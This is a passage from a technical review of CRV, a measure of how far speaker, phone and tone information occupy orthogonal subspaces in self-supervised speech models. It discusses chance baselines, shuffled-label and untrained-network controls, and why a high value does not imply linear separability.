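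Removing the phone directions also leaves most of the variance among tones, far more than in the untrained model. Tone\Ph depends most on the test language. In every model, it is highest for Mandarin, lower for Vietnamese and lowest for Thai. Gubian and colleagues connect this order with how strongly tones and phones depend on each other in each language. Models pretrained on a tonal language score slightly higher than the others.

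### The irregularity at layer 11

In the English wav2vec 2.0 model, Ph\Spk departs from its otherwise steady trend at layer 11. At the same layer, classifiers for phones, tones and speakers lose accuracy sharply in both the English and French wav2vec 2.0 models. In layers 11 and 12 of the French model, classifiers identify speakers even less accurately than they do in the untrained network.

To look for a cause, Gubian and colleagues measured the lengths of the centroid vectors in each layer. The average length is close to the length of the average vector, so the centroids form a cloud away from the origin rather than a shell around it. At layer 11 of the French model, the average length stays the same but the standard deviation of the lengths falls steeply. The standard deviation falls less in the Mandarin model and doesn't change much in the English model. Vector length therefore doesn't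 explain the irregularity, since the English model has it without the fall. Gubian and colleagues say they have no explanation.

Checking the standard deviation of the vector lengths could hardly have settled the question. When a compact cloud of vectors lies far from the origin, each vector's length depends almost entirely on its position along the line from the origin to the cloud's centre. The check therefore mainly measures the spread along one of the 768 directions, whereas CRV depends on the spread along all of them.

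Gubian and colleagues suspect the architecture, because layers 11 and 12 of wav2vec 2.0 also stand out in Mohamed and colleagues' results. But HuBERT and WavLM have nearly the same architecture as wav2vec 2.0 and differ from it mainly in what they learn to predict, so the training objective is at least as likely a cause. An experiment by Choi and colleagues also suggests that the objective matters. They blanked out about 200 milliseconds of audio and measured how closely each layer's representation of the gap matched its representation of the original sound. In HuBERT and WavLM the match improves up to the top layer, but in wav2vec 2.0 it peaks at an intermediate layer and then declines. The objective cannot be the only cause, though, because Gubian and colleagues report the severe loss of accuracy only for the English and French models, and all four models share the same objective.

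### What single speaker directions encode

A high Ph\Spk shows that speaker differences lie mostly outside the phone subspace, but not what those differences are. To find out, Janse van Rensburg, van Niekerk and Kamper (2026), in *Interpreting Speaker Characteristics in the Dimensions of Self-Supervised Speech Features*, averaged the frames of each utterance, ran PCA on the averages, and measured how closely each of the first 50 directions correlates with properties such as pitch, loudness and gender. WavLM gave the strongest correlations for most properties, so they took a detailed look at layer 6 of its large version, which has 1,024 numbers per frame.

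The leading direction correlates with average pitch and the speaker's gender. It also has the strongest correlation with jitter, which is instability in pitch, and with the balance between harmonic sound and noise. The second direction correlates with intensity and speaking rate. The fourth correlates with the second formant, one of the resonances of the vocal tract, and the eleventh with voicing and the amount of high-frequency energy. The first and third formants best match much later directions, 26 and 24 respectively.

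These late matches are weaker evidence than the early ones. The correlations come from 100 utterances by ten people, and Janse van Rensburg and colleagues picked the best of many directions for each property, which will produce some matches by luck. Unlike speaker centroids, utterance averages also vary with the recording as well as the voice, so a direction for intensity partly reflects how loud the recording is.

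Resynthesis provides a stronger test. Janse van Rensburg and colleagues added a multiple of one direction to every frame of an utterance and converted the result back into sound. Moving along the leading direction shifted the average pitch between 100 and 300 Hz and changed the intensity by only about 5 dB. Moving along the second direction could shift the intensity between 40 and 70 dB. PCA directions are perpendicular by construction, so the right angles between them are not evidence of independence. Better evidence is that the sound mostly did not change in several ways at once, although it could have. Moving along the directions matched to the first formant, jitter, shimmer (variation in intensity) and the noise balance had no systematic effect.

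A leading speaker direction that encodes pitch would help explain why tones overlap with speakers more than phones do, since tones consist largely of pitch movements. This link is still a conjecture, because the WavLM result comes from English speech and Gubian and colleagues did not examine which speaker directions the tones share.

A later experiment found pitch in both the content and the speaker information. Janse van Rensburg, van Niekerk and Kamper (2026), in *Interpreting Content and Speaker Characteristics in Factorised Self-Supervised Subspaces*, split the frames of WavLM's layer 6 into a content matrix shared by all speakers and a separate matrix for each speaker. Multiplying the content matrix by a speaker's matrix approximates that speaker's original frames. Pitch dominates the leading dimension of variation between speakers and appears more weakly in the twelfth content dimension.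 Raising or lowering the pitch a long way through the speaker matrix changed the speaker's apparent gender, but making the same change through the content matrix did not. This is probably because the speaker matrix holds a person's average pitch and the content matrix holds the rises and falls in pitch. The method factors the frames into a product of matrices and does not divide the frame space into two subspaces, so these results have no direct counterpart in CRV.

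### Groups of speakers

*Speaker Group Encoding in Self-supervised Speech Recognition Models* applies Liu and colleagues' cosines to gender, age, dialect and similar categories, comparing each with speaker identity. The model is a large WavLM fine-tuned to transcribe speech. During fine-tuning, one extra classifier rewarded speaker information at layer 10 and another penalised it at layer 21. At layer 10, the leading directions of every category line up with the leading speaker directions. In one of the two datasets, the directions for gender and native-speaker status line up with them much less at layer 21. The paper attributes this to the penalty forcing these categories into dimensions orthogonal to speaker identity.

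The centroid of all women is a weighted average of the individual women's centroids, and the same holds for men. If the group and speaker centroids come from the same recordings, the difference between the two group centroids therefore lies inside the full speaker subspace. At layer 21 gender follows weaker speaker directions than at layer 10, but it has not left the speaker subspace.

### Keeping neighbouring phones apart

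A frame's representation also contains information about the phones before and after the current one. If it recorded only that a voiced sound was present, it would be unclear whether the current phone or the previous one was voiced. Choi and colleagues proposed that the models resolve this ambiguity by using a different subspace for each position.

To test the idea, they represented a property such as voicing, the vibration of the vocal folds, by a vector. They averaged the middle frames of all consonants that have the property and subtracted the average for consonants that lack it. Sorting the same frames by whether the *previous* phone was voiced gave another voicing vector. Eight properties at five positions, from two phones back to two phones ahead, gave 40 vectors to compare.

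In the final layer of the large WavLM, vectors for different positions are close to perpendicular. This holds for both English sentences and recorded words from 95 languages absent from the training data. The angles between vectors within a position follow roughly the same pattern at every position. Vectors for high and low vowels point in opposing directions, and vectors for nasal and voiced consonants point in similar directions. The model thus appears to use the same arrangement of speech sounds for each position, but in a separate set of directions. The vectors get shorter as the position gets farther from the current phone.

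The change from one set of directions to the next happens at phone boundaries rather than after a fixed time. When a voiced phone follows a voiceless one, the frames before the boundary resemble the vector for "the next phone is voiced", and those after it resemble the vector for "the current phone is voiced". On average, the curves showing similarity to these two vectors cross at the boundary that human annotators marked.

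Choi and colleagues found the same contrast in every layer of wav2vec 2.0, HuBERT and WavLM, where vectors from one position have larger cosines with each other than with the remaining vectors. This test is easy to pass, because the vectors from one position include related pairs, such as high and low vowels, that would be aligned or opposed in any sensible representation. The near-right angle between voicing in the current phone and voicing in the previous one is stronger evidence of separation. Neighbouring consonants in English often agree in voicing, as in "cats" and "dogs", which would tend to make the two averages more similar. These comparisons all use plain cosines, which don't account for variance.

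In *Cluster Assignments in Soft Targets Shape Speech Representations*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) study S-JEPA, a model that learns to predict probabilities over clusters of sounds. They altered these target probabilities during training, then tested how well linear classifiers and regressions could recover phones and acoustic detail. Phone accuracy was 0.12 to 1.55 percentage points higher with the original targets. This shows that the targets affect what a probe can recover, but the study did not measure whether the speaker and phone subspaces are orthogonal.

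### A pattern in averages and in single frames

CRV uses only centroids, and a pattern in averages may be absent from the individual frames. Word timing is an example. In *Deep Speech Representations Track Word Timing along a Low-Dimensional Circular Trajectory*, Naowarat, Tang and Goldwater (2026) grouped words by duration, averaged their frames at each time step, and ran PCA on the results. In ten trained models, the top two directions accounted for 54% to 79% of the variance among these averages. In the plane they define, the average word traces a rough circle that starts at the word's onset and nearly closes by its end.

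Log Mel features and an untrained version of the speech recogniser Whisper gave no such circle. Untrained HuBERT gave a flatter one, and it had also reached a fairly high Ph\Spk. Naowarat and colleagues then predicted word boundaries in running speech, placing one wherever the frames completed a turn. This time they estimated the plane with LEACE, a method for erasing concepts. The boundaries predicted from trained HuBERT scored 64.3% on a measure that combines misses and false alarms. The method did not perform well with untrained HuBERT, although the averages had shown no clear qualitative difference between the two models.

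## What value would chance give?

Two random directions in a space of many dimensions are usually close to orthogonal. The squared cosines between a random direction and the d axes add up to 1, so by symmetry each averages 1/d. In 768 dimensions, a typical cosine is about 1/√768 = 0.036, which is an angle of about 88 degrees. Unrelated speaker and phone directions would therefore be nearly orthogonal too, so a CRV near 1 means little without a baseline.

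Four baselines are available: directions drawn uniformly at random, directions drawn from the data's covariance, subspaces estimated from shuffled labels, and untrained networks. Each controls for something different, and they can give very different values. The published baselines for CRV are untrained networks and log Mel features. The expected CRVs below for the other baselines were calculated for this report and are not published results.

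### Directions drawn uniformly at random

In a d-dimensional space, any d perpendicular directions together carry all of a dataset's variance. If the directions are chosen at random, each carries the same share on average, so collapsing one of them removes an average of 1/d of the variance, however that variance is distributed.

In the CRV formula, this replaces every loss aⱼ with 1/d. The weights t₁ + t₂ + t₃ + ... add up to p₁ + 2p₂ + 3p₃ + ..., because the share pⱼ appears in the first j weights. That sum is the average position of X's variance in its own list of directions, or the mean index. So

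expected CRV(Y\X) = 1 − (mean index of X's directions)/d

The 39 phone centroids vary along at most 38 directions. If they vary equally along all 38, the mean index is 19.5, and for a model with 768 dimensions the expected CRV is 0.975. Individual draws stay close to this average, with a standard deviation of about 0.001 if Y also varies equally along 38 directions.

Equal variances give the lowest baseline for a given number of directions. With shares of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the mean index is only 1.5, and the expected value in 768 dimensions rises to 0.998. A Ph\Spk of 0.95, though close to a perfect score of 1, means that the speaker directions remove at least about twice as much phone variance as random directions would.

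The table gives the expected value when X varies equally along all its directions. Gubian and colleagues used data with four to six tones and kept 35 directions for phones and for speakers.

| Source of the removed directions | Number of directions | 40 dimensions | 512 dimensions | 768 dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 tones | 3 | 0.950 | 0.996 | 0.997 |
| 6 tones | 5 | 0.925 | 0.994 | 0.996 |
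| Phones or speakers, top 35 | 35 | 0.550 | 0.965 | 0.977 |
| 39 phones | 38 | 0.513 | 0.962 | 0.975 |

Removing tone directions can hardly lower a CRV by chance because there are so few of them, so a high Ph\Tone is less informative than an equally high Ph\Spk. The number of classes in Y affects the spread but not the expected value. Under this baseline, Tone\Spk and Ph\Spk have the same expected value because the speaker directions supply the mean index in both cases. But with four tones, Tone\Spk depends on only three tone directions, and the standard deviation rises from about 0.001 to about 0.004. This increase is too small to explain a clear gap between Tone\Spk and Ph\Spk.

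### Why log Mel features are not a fair comparison

The 40-dimensional column shows that Mohamed and colleagues' log Mel features have a much lower chance level than the models. CPC-big outscores them on Ph\Spk, but random directions would also score higher in 512 dimensions than in 40. If the speaker centroids vary equally along their 39 directions, random directions would score 0.96 in 512 dimensions and 0.50 in 40.

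In 40 dimensions, a speaker subspace of 39 dimensions and a phone subspace of 38 must share at least 37, so they can't be orthogonal. Log Mel features can therefore score well only if speakers and phones have most of their variance along different directions within the shared space. If a few directions hold most of the variance, as is likely for acoustic features, the mean index is low and the baseline rises again, reaching 0.90 for a mean index of 4. A fair comparison needs the actual variances for each representation.

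### The cosines reported for CPC-big

Liu and colleagues report that in CPC-big, the cosine between a speaker direction and its most closely aligned phone direction averages 0.13. Under the uniform baseline, a random cosine in 512 dimensions has a standard deviation of 1/√512 = 0.044, and the largest of 39 such cosines, ignoring sign, has an expected value of about 0.11. The reported average is therefore only slightly above what unrelated directions would give.

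The highest value is further from chance. Liu and colleagues compared 20 speaker directions with 39 phone directions, giving 780 cosines. The largest of 780 random cosines would be about 0.15, but the largest they found was 0.26, nearly six standard deviations from zero. At least one pair of directions in CPC-big therefore overlaps more than expected by chance. The overlap is small, but it goes against the idea that training pushes the speaker and phone directions further apart than random ones.

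### Random subspaces in studies of other networks

Some recent studies do report values for matched random subspaces. In *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions*, Park, Pyun and Jo (2026) examined language models that choose a wrong answer even though a linear probe can recover the right one from their activations. They trained one probe to predict the right answer and another to predict the option the model would choose, and took the subspace spanned by each probe's weights. They then computed the mean principal angle between the two subspaces by pairing their most closely aligned directions, one pair after another, and averaging the angles within the pairs.

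The mean angle was between 60 and 80 degrees in the middle layers and close to 90 in the late ones. For comparison, Park and colleagues processed random probe weights in the same way and got an average angle of about 88.7 degrees over 100 draws. The two subspaces in the late layers therefore look unrelated. This supports the conclusion that the two probes share almost no directions, but not that the model actively keeps the two signals apart.

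A second measure shows that the signals are nonetheless related. Park and colleagues projected the activations onto each subspace and compared the resulting patterns over many questions, using a similarity score called CKA. The scores were between 0.4 and 0.8, while random subspaces gave at most about 0.2. They explain that two projections can stay correlated even if the subspaces barely overlap, when the activations vary much more in some directions than others.

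The figure of 88.7 degrees applies only to subspaces the size of Park and colleagues', which have at most three dimensions in a space of roughly 4,000. Two random 38-dimensional subspaces of a 768-dimensional space would have a mean principal angle of about 79 degrees, so a mean angle of 79 degrees between phone and speaker subspaces of that size would not be evidence of overlap.

*Low-Dimensional and Transversely Curved Optimization Dynamics in Grokking* (Xu, 2026) provides an extreme case, though it studies the weights of small networks during training instead of their activations. Xu found the main directions in which the attention weights move, then applied two training steps in both orders and tested whether the difference between the outcomes lay outside the subspace spanned by those directions. In all 36 conditions, the share of the difference's length outside the subspace was 1.000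 within numerical precision. But the full space has about 290,000 dimensions and the subspace has at most 24, so almost any vector would give the same result.

Xu acknowledges this and treats only the comparison with random subspaces as meaningful. The learned subspace captured 1.8 to 2.9 times as much of the difference as a random subspace of the same size. So although the vectors are nearly orthogonal to the learned subspace, they are less so than to a random one. The abstract wrongly presents this ratio as evidence that the vectors are orthogonal "even relative to random baselines".

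### Directions drawn from the data's own covariance

A uniform draw gives every direction the same chance, but a network's activations vary much more along some directions than others. Speaker and phone directions both come from those activations, so both tend to lie where the activations vary most. To account for this, one can draw random directions in proportion to the variance of the activations.

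Neuroscientists have used a chance baseline for a decade. For *Reorganization between preparatory and movement population responses in motor cortex* (2016), Elsayed, Lara and colleagues trained two monkeys to wait for a signal before reaching for a target, and recorded 127 neurons in one animal and 98 in the other. If each neuron's firing rate is one dimension, the activity at any moment is a point in a space of 127 or 98 dimensions. The researchers asked whether the activity occupies the same subspace when the animal prepares a movement as when it makes one.

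They ran PCA on each period separately, kept ten directions from each, and defined an alignment index:

alignment index = (preparation variance along the top ten movement directions) / (preparation variance along the top ten preparation directions)

The denominator is the most variance any ten directions could capture, so the index runs from 0 for orthogonal subspaces to 1 for complete overlap. For example, if the preparation directions capture 80% of the preparation variance and the movement directions capture 8% of it, the index is 0.1. Unlike CRV, the index treats the ten directions alike once they are chosen.

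Both monkeys had an index close to zero. This alone would not be surprising, since ten uniformly random directions in a space of 127 dimensions capture only 10/127, or 8%, of the variance. Elsayed and colleagues therefore used a stricter test, sampling 10,000 random subspaces according to the covariance of the neurons over the whole task. This is like drawing vectors from a cloud with the same shape as the data and then making them perpendicular to each other. The measured index was significantly lower than these samples gave (p < 0.001), so the two subspaces overlapped less than random subspaces of the space the neurons actually use.

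The two periods still contain related information, an arrangement Elsayed and colleagues call "orthogonal but linked". A linear function of the activity in the preparation subspace predicted the later activity in the movement subspace, with an R² of 0.95 for one monkey and 0.97 for the other.

The method is still in use. *Neural geometry in the human hippocampus enables generalization across spatial position* (2026) compares activity related to a player's own position with activity related to the prey being chased. It draws 1,000 random ten-dimensional subspaces from the covariance of the two combined, and its p-value is the fraction of these subspaces with a lower alignment index than the measured one.

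### What this baseline would give for speech

Suppose that the 38 phone directions hold 60% of the total variance of the frames, split equally among them, and that the phone centroids also vary equally along them. A direction drawn from the covariance then has on average 60% of its squared length inside the phone subspace, and collapsing it removes 0.6/38, or about 1.6%, of the phone variance. That is about 12 times as much as collapsing a direction drawn uniformly in 768 dimensions, which removes 1/768, or 0.13%.

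The losses add up over many directions. If the frames' remaining variance is spread evenly over the other 730 dimensions, 38 perpendicular draws of equal weight give an expected CRV of about 0.74, compared with 0.975 for uniform draws. A measured value of 0.90 would fall between the two baselines, meaning that the speaker directions avoid the phone subspace better than typical directions of variation in the data, but not as well as directions chosen without regard to the data.

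The measured isotropy of the frames gives a rough idea of what this baseline might be in real models. Mohamed and colleagues found a participation ratio of about 139 for the frames in the most isotropic layer they measured. If the phone centroids spread their variance over directions in the same proportions as the frames, one draw removes about 1/139 of the phone variance instead of 1/768. With a mean index of 19.5, the expected CRV is then about 0.86. It would usually be lower in less isotropic layers, so a baseline for one layer can't be used for another, even when both have 768 dimensions.

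The result also depends on which data supply the covariance. *Value and choice as separable and stable representations in orbitofrontal cortex* (2020) tests directions that encode an animal's choices against random vectors drawn this way. It warns against reducing the data to their leading principal components beforehand, because that would confine the random vectors to too small a space and overestimate the probability of a chance match. Drawing directions only from the space that the centroids span could cause the same error with CRV. For 39 phones and 40 speakers, that space has at most 77 dimensions, and uniform draws within it would give an expected CRV of only 0.75.

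Noise has the opposite effect. In *Interplay between external inputs and recurrent dynamics during movement preparation and execution*, Bachschmid-Romano, Hatsopoulos and Brunel (2023) built a model of motor cortex and compared it with recordings using Elsayed and colleagues' index and baseline. Adding noise introduced extra random dimensions and lowered both the index and its random baseline, so a fall in the index can come from noise alone.

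The alignment index also depends on how many directions are kept. *Motor cortex flexibly deploys a high-dimensional repertoire of subskills* (2025) points out that the index must be 1 if one keeps as many directions as there are neurons, and that it can be low if one keeps only one direction, even when the two conditions share others. The study keeps 15. CRV avoids a fixed cutoff by weighting the directions, but its baseline must still use the same weights as the real data.

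### Subspaces estimated from shuffled labels

To compute a shuffled-label baseline, one randomly reassigns the labels among the frames, then computes centroids, runs PCA and calculates CRV exactly as with the real labels. Shuffling doesn't change the frames themselves, the number of classes or the number of frames in each class.

The subspace obtained from the shuffled centroids approximates a draw from the data's covariance rather than a uniform draw. If C is the covariance of the frames, the centroid of N randomly chosen frames differs from the overall mean by a random amount with covariance C/N. Dividing by N shrinks the scatter equally in every direction, so the shuffled centroids still spread out mostly where the frames vary most. In the example with 60% of the variance in the phone subspace, this baseline would give about 0.77 for 39 equally large groups, close to the 0.74 from direct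 draws. The small difference arises because PCA sorts the shuffled directions by variance and gives them unequal weights.

Direct draws do not account for unequal group sizes. If one phone has a tenth as many frames as another, its shuffled centroid has ten times the variance. The rarest phones then dominate the shuffled subspace, because CRV weights all centroids equally.

CRV also can't show that shuffled centroids hardly differ from each other. Eight minutes of speech at 10 milliseconds per frame gives 48,000 frames per speaker. With that many independent frames, the variance of a shuffled centroid is only 1/48,000 of the variance of the frames. But CRV uses shares of variance, so it would treat these tiny random differences the same way as real differences between voices. The total variance of both the real and the shuffled centroids is therefore worth reporting too.

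Successive frames are not independent, however. They usually belong to the same phone, and their vectors draw on overlapping stretches of audio. Shuffling single frames removes this dependence, so the shuffled centroids vary less than centroids of real, continuous stretches of speech would. One remedy is to shuffle longer pieces, which for phones means reassigning the label of each complete phone instead of each frame.

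The natural unit for shuffling speaker labels is the whole recording, since every frame in it has the same speaker. Averaging over a recording cancels much of the difference between phones but preserves the voice. The centroids of randomly grouped recordings therefore differ mainly in their mix of speakers, and their principal directions may largely recover the real speaker subspace. Ph\Spk would then be about the same with real and shuffled labels, even if the phone and speaker subspaces were perfectly orthogonal. Shuffling recordings tests whether the speaker labels matter beyond the differences between recordings, so it is a poor baseline for orthogonality.

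A related control estimates how much two datasets would overlap if there were no real difference between them. *Closed-loop error damping in human BCI using pre-error motor cortex activity* (2026), a study of a brain-computer interface, notes that noise or too little data can lower the alignment index below 1 even for samples from the same subspace. It therefore estimates the alignment to expect between samples from one condition. It divides each session's data into 40 chunks to limit the effect of correlated neighbouring samples.

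The equivalent for CRV would be to compute the phone centroids twice, from separate halves of the recordings, and collapse the directions of one set in the other. If the estimates are stable, the result should be close to the self-CRV of the phones, which is always below 0.5. A much higher value would mean the estimated directions are unreliable and that noise could also be raising Ph\Spk.

### Untrained networks

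Comparing a trained network with an untrained one of the same architecture, using the same audio and labels, shows what training changes. The comparison does not show what chance would give, because random weights do not produce random speaker and phone directions.

Random layers preserve much of the structure of their input, which is why van den Oord and colleagues' phone probe did far better than guessing even on an untrained network. If the strongest contrast in the audio, such as that between loud and quiet frames, survives the random layers, both phones and speakers may differ along it. That would explain why they share leading directions in untrained CPC-big.

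If one direction holds 70% of the phone variance and is also the leading speaker direction, Ph\Spk is at most 0.3, although the uniform baseline is above 0.95 in either 512 or 768 dimensions. The covariance baseline would also fall. If the same direction holds 70% of the frame variance and the rest is spread thinly over the other directions, a direction drawn from the covariance has on average nearly half of its squared length along the leading direction. Collapsing the drawn direction would remove about a third of the phone variance.

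A rise in Ph\Spk during training can therefore have two causes. Training may turn the speaker directions away from the phone directions, or it may spread the variance over more directions, so that any two sets of directions overlap less. Mohamed and colleagues' self-CRVs show that training spreads the phone centroids more evenly. The gap between trained and untrained CPC-big combines both effects, and only a covariance baseline for each network could separate them.

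The same problem affects the comparison between tones and phones. Gubian and colleagues base it partly on how close Tone\Spk is to its untrained value, but that gap also depends on how much tones and speakers overlap before training. If the untrained value is already high, training can raise it only a little.

The value for an untrained network can also vary with its initial weights. Both Mohamed and colleagues and Gubian and colleagues used only one untrained network per architecture, so they could not estimate this variation. Running several initialisations would show whether untrained HuBERT's fairly high Ph\Spk in its final layers is typical of the architecture or partly due to chance.

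## Does a high value show that the information is linearly separable?

A high CRV does not show that the information is linearly separable. CRV compares the directions in which class averages differ, while linear separability depends on whether a flat boundary can divide the individual frames. In small constructed examples, a high CRV and linear separability can each occur without the other. Mohamed and colleagues argue that encoding two kinds of information in orthogonal subspaces makes them easy to disentangle, which is true for some representations.

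### What separability requires

Two classes are linearly separable if a hyperplane (the equivalent of a straight line in a plane) divides their frames without error. *Understanding Deep Neural Networks via Linear Separability of Hidden Layers* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) gives an equivalent condition using the difference vectors obtained by subtracting each frame of one class from each frame of the other. The classes are separable exactly when all these vectors lie on the same side of some hyperplane through the origin. This condition depends on every pair of frames from the two classes, whereas the two centroids retain only the average difference.

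Speech frames rarely meet such a strict condition, so it is useful to measure the degree of separability. In *Directional Linear Separability of Neural Representations*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2026) consider only boundaries that keep every frame of a chosen target class on one side, and select the one with the fewest frames of the other class on that side. Their measure is 1 minus the ratio of these other-class frames to target frames. If the selected boundary leaves 30 frames of the other class on the same side as 100 target frames, the measure is 0.7. It reaches 1 only when the classes are fully separable. Like CRV, it can change when the two classes swap roles, because only the target class has to lie entirely on one side.

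### Separable but not orthogonal

Suppose that a model has two speakers and two phones. Write s for the speaker and p for the phone, each either +1 or −1, and let every frame be

z = s·(1, 0) + p·(0.71, 0.71)

The speaker axis and the phone axis meet at 45 degrees. The squared cosine is 0.5, so collapsing the speaker direction removes half of the phone variance and Ph\Spk is 0.5. The four possible frames are (1.71, 0.71), (0.29, −0.71), (−0.29, 0.71) and (−1.71, −0.71), and linear rules still recover both labels without error. The sign of the second number gives the phone, and the first number minus the second gives the speaker.

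An oblique projection can recover even the lost variance. Ordinary collapsing moves each frame to the nearest point on the line perpendicular to the speaker axis, which leaves the phones at 0.71 and −0.71. An oblique projection instead slides each frame parallel to the speaker axis until it reaches the phone axis. Both speakers' frames for one phone then land on the same point, at the full distance from the other phone. Naowarat and colleagues point out that the erasure method LEACE generally uses this kind of projection.

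Orthogonality does help when the frames are noisy. With random noise of standard deviation 0.5 in every direction, a classifier that ignores the speaker completely identifies the phone 92% of the time, compared with 98% if the axes were at right angles. The oblique projection can't make up the difference, because it stretches the noise and the distance between the phones by the same factor.

### A linear map can change the value almost at will

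Suppose we now replace every frame (x, y) with (x − y, 1.41y). This map is invertible, so it loses no information. It sends the speaker axis to (1, 0) and the phone axis to (0, 1), and CRV rises from 0.5 to 1. But the classifier that ignores the speaker still identifies the phone 92% of the time, because the map also skews the noise. In this example, the classifier's accuracy can therefore be either 92% or 98% when CRV is 1, depending on the shape of the noise.

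A linear map can also lower the value. If the speaker and phone axes start at right angles, the map from (x, y) to (x + y, 0.1y) leaves the speaker axis at (1, 0) but moves the phone axis from (0, 1) to (1, 0.1), which lowers CRV from 1 to 0.01.

Transforming the frames with an invertible matrix does not change what a linear classifier can achieve. Yao, Li and Liu (2026) explain in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* that a matching change to the classifier's weights reproduces all its old scores. Wei and colleagues prove that their measure also keeps its value under any linear map that sends different points to different points, with or without a shift. A trained probe may still behave differently after the map. Many training procedures penalise large weights, and Yao and colleagues note that this penalty depends on lengths, which the map changes.

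The same argument applies to real models. According to Yao and colleagues, invertible maps preserve the dimension of subspaces and the way they intersect, but not angles or lengths. If two subspaces have no direction in common, some invertible map makes them orthogonal. In a 512-dimensional network, the subspaces spanned by the 39 speaker directions and the 38 phone directions will normally have no direction in common, even in untrained CPC-big, where the leading speaker and phone directions are strongly aligned. So a suitable map could bring trained and untrained CPC-big to the same CRV of 1. No invertible map could do this for the 40-dimensional log Mel features, where the two subspaces may have to share 37 directions.

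CRV depends on angles and lengths in two steps. PCA uses them to rank the directions of X by variance, and collapsing uses them to determine which directions are perpendicular. The span of the centroids doesn't depend on them, and a linear transformation of the data transforms the span in the same way.

Whether this undermines a reported value depends on where in the network the vectors come from. A transformer's attention layers compare "query" vectors with "key" vectors. Transforming all the queries by an invertible matrix and all the keys by a compensating one doesn't change the network's output, so Yao and colleagues conclude that angles among queries or among keys are not properties of the function the model computes. The same change doesn't affect the residual stream, the running sum that passes from layer to layer. The speech studies use layer outputs rather than queries or keys, so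 this particular objection doesn't apply to them.

Preprocessing is a more ordinary risk. Dividing each of the 768 numbers by its standard deviation before the analysis is an invertible linear map, and it will generally change CRV. *Representational Atoms in Neural Networks* (2026) argues that the usual inner product may not be the right one for neural representations and proposes another, under which the basic directions of a representation are orthogonal by definition. With that inner product, right angles between those directions would no longer be a finding about the network.

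### Orthogonal but entangled

For the opposite case, let s and p be +1 or −1 as before, and let each frame be

h = (0.1s, 0.1p, s·p)

Averaging over the phones cancels the second and third numbers, so the speaker centroids are (0.1, 0, 0) and (−0.1, 0, 0). Averaging over the speakers gives phone centroids of (0, 0.1, 0) and (0, −0.1, 0). The two directions are perpendicular, and CRV is 1 both ways.

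The variances of these frames along the three axes are 0.01, 0.01 and 1, so 98% of the variance lies along the third axis, where neither set of centroids varies. Changing the phone from −1 to +1 raises the value on the third axis by 2 for one speaker and lowers it by 2 for the other, so the changes cancel in the average.

Without noise, a linear classifier could still identify the phone perfectly from the second number, however small that number is. With noise of standard deviation 0.5, it can't. If the speaker is known, the two phones are about 2 units apart, and a classifier is right about 98% of the time. A single linear classifier for both speakers has to rely on the shared phone axis, where the phones are only 0.2 apart, and is right about 58% of the time.

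### What the centroids leave out

Both examples are cases of a standard decomposition from the analysis of variance. Any frame representation can be written as

z = mean + speaker effect + phone effect + interaction + noise

A speaker's effect is the same for all phones, and a phone's effect is the same for all speakers. The interaction is what remains specific to a speaker-phone combination after accounting for both effects, and the noise is the variation among frames of the same combination. If every speaker uses every phone equally often, the speaker centroids contain only the mean and the speaker effects, and the phone centroids contain only the mean and the phone effects. CRV compares only these two sets of effects.

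The interaction for each speaker-phone pair is the pair's mean minus the speaker's mean and the phone's mean, plus the overall mean. Liu and colleagues already computed the pair means, so reporting the share of variance due to interaction alongside CRV would take little extra work.

Real speech models are clearly much less entangled than the constructed example. One linear probe for all 40 speakers identified about 75% of phones in CPC-big, which would be impossible if the phone effects were tiny compared with everything else. Liu and colleagues also ran a discrimination test called ABX, which bears on the interaction more directly. It compares recordings of two short sound sequences, such as "aba" and "apa", from one speaker with a third recording of one of those sequences, and checks which is closer. The error rate for CPC-big is 3.38% when the third recording comes from the same speaker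 and 4.11% when it comes from a different speaker. In the constructed example, the test would be wrong nearly every time across speakers, because the third axis is reversed. The gap is wider for APC, at 6.77% and 9.83%, but ordinary speaker effects could account for some of it, since they also change the distances.

Mohamed and colleagues also tested phone classifiers on the speakers used in training and on new speakers, and found little difference. The comparison can't reveal this kind of interaction, because each classifier was fitted to many speakers at once. In the entangled example, such a classifier would score 58% in both cases. A better check is to train a separate phone probe for each speaker and measure how far it outperforms the shared one, with the same amount of training data.

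The noise term matters even without any interaction. Suppose two phone centroids are 2 units apart. If the frames scatter around them with a standard deviation of 0.2, a linear classifier makes practically no errors. With a standard deviation of 2, it is right only 69% of the time. The centroids and CRV are the same in both cases. Linear discriminant analysis, one of the subspace estimators that Naowarat and colleagues compare, accounts for the spread within classes, but centroid PCA does not. Measures based on class means are also sensitive to outliers, as Zhang and colleagues find. If one frame in a hundred lies 50 units away from the others, it shifts the centroid by half a unit, though a classifier could get the other 99 right.

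### When speakers use phones unequally

The decomposition assumed that all speakers use all phones equally often. In recorded speech they don't, because people say different things, so each speaker's centroid also contains a weighted average of the phone effects, with weights that depend on what that person said.

Suppose two speakers have effects of 0.3 and −0.3 along one axis, and two phones have effects of 1 and −1 along a perpendicular axis, with no interaction. The true CRV is 1. If one speaker produces the two phones in a 60:40 ratio and the other in a 40:60 ratio, with the same total number of frames each, the speaker centroids become (0.3, 0.2) and (−0.3, −0.2), so the speakers appear to differ along the phone axis. The phone centroids shift much less, to (0.06, 1) and (−0.06, −1). CRV falls to 0.64, although the representation has not changed.

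The same unequal counts can also make the measured CRV too high. If the true speaker effects are (0.3, −0.2) and (−0.3, 0.2), the correct value is 0.69, but the unequal counts cancel the part of these effects along the phone axis, and the measured value rises to 0.996.

Unequal phone counts distort speaker centroids more than unequal speaker counts distort phone centroids, because phones differ from each other much more than speakers do in these models. To estimate the effect roughly, suppose that each of 39 phones makes up about 2.6% of a speaker's frames, and that this share varies by a tenth of its value from speaker to speaker. If speaker effects are a tenth as large as phone effects, the unequal counts add only about 3% to the variance of the speaker centroids. With short recordings or a handful of fixed sentences per speaker, the shares vary more, and the added variance grows with the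 square of that variation.

Balanced averaging removes the problem by first averaging the frames of each speaker-phone pair, then averaging each speaker's pair means with equal weight, rather than averaging all of the speaker's frames together. In the example with ratios of 60:40 and 40:60, this restores the speaker centroids to (0.3, 0) and (−0.3, 0), and CRV returns to 1. Liu and colleagues' pair means are enough to compute the balanced version.

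Balancing adds noise when a phone is rare, because a pair mean based on five frames counts as much as one based on five thousand. If a speaker never produces a phone, the pair has no mean, and one must either drop that phone or estimate the speaker and phone effects jointly by regression.

### Variance is not information

CRV weights directions by variance, but how well a classifier can separate classes along a direction depends on the distance between them relative to the noise. A direction with very little variance can still separate the classes perfectly if the noise is small enough compared with that distance.

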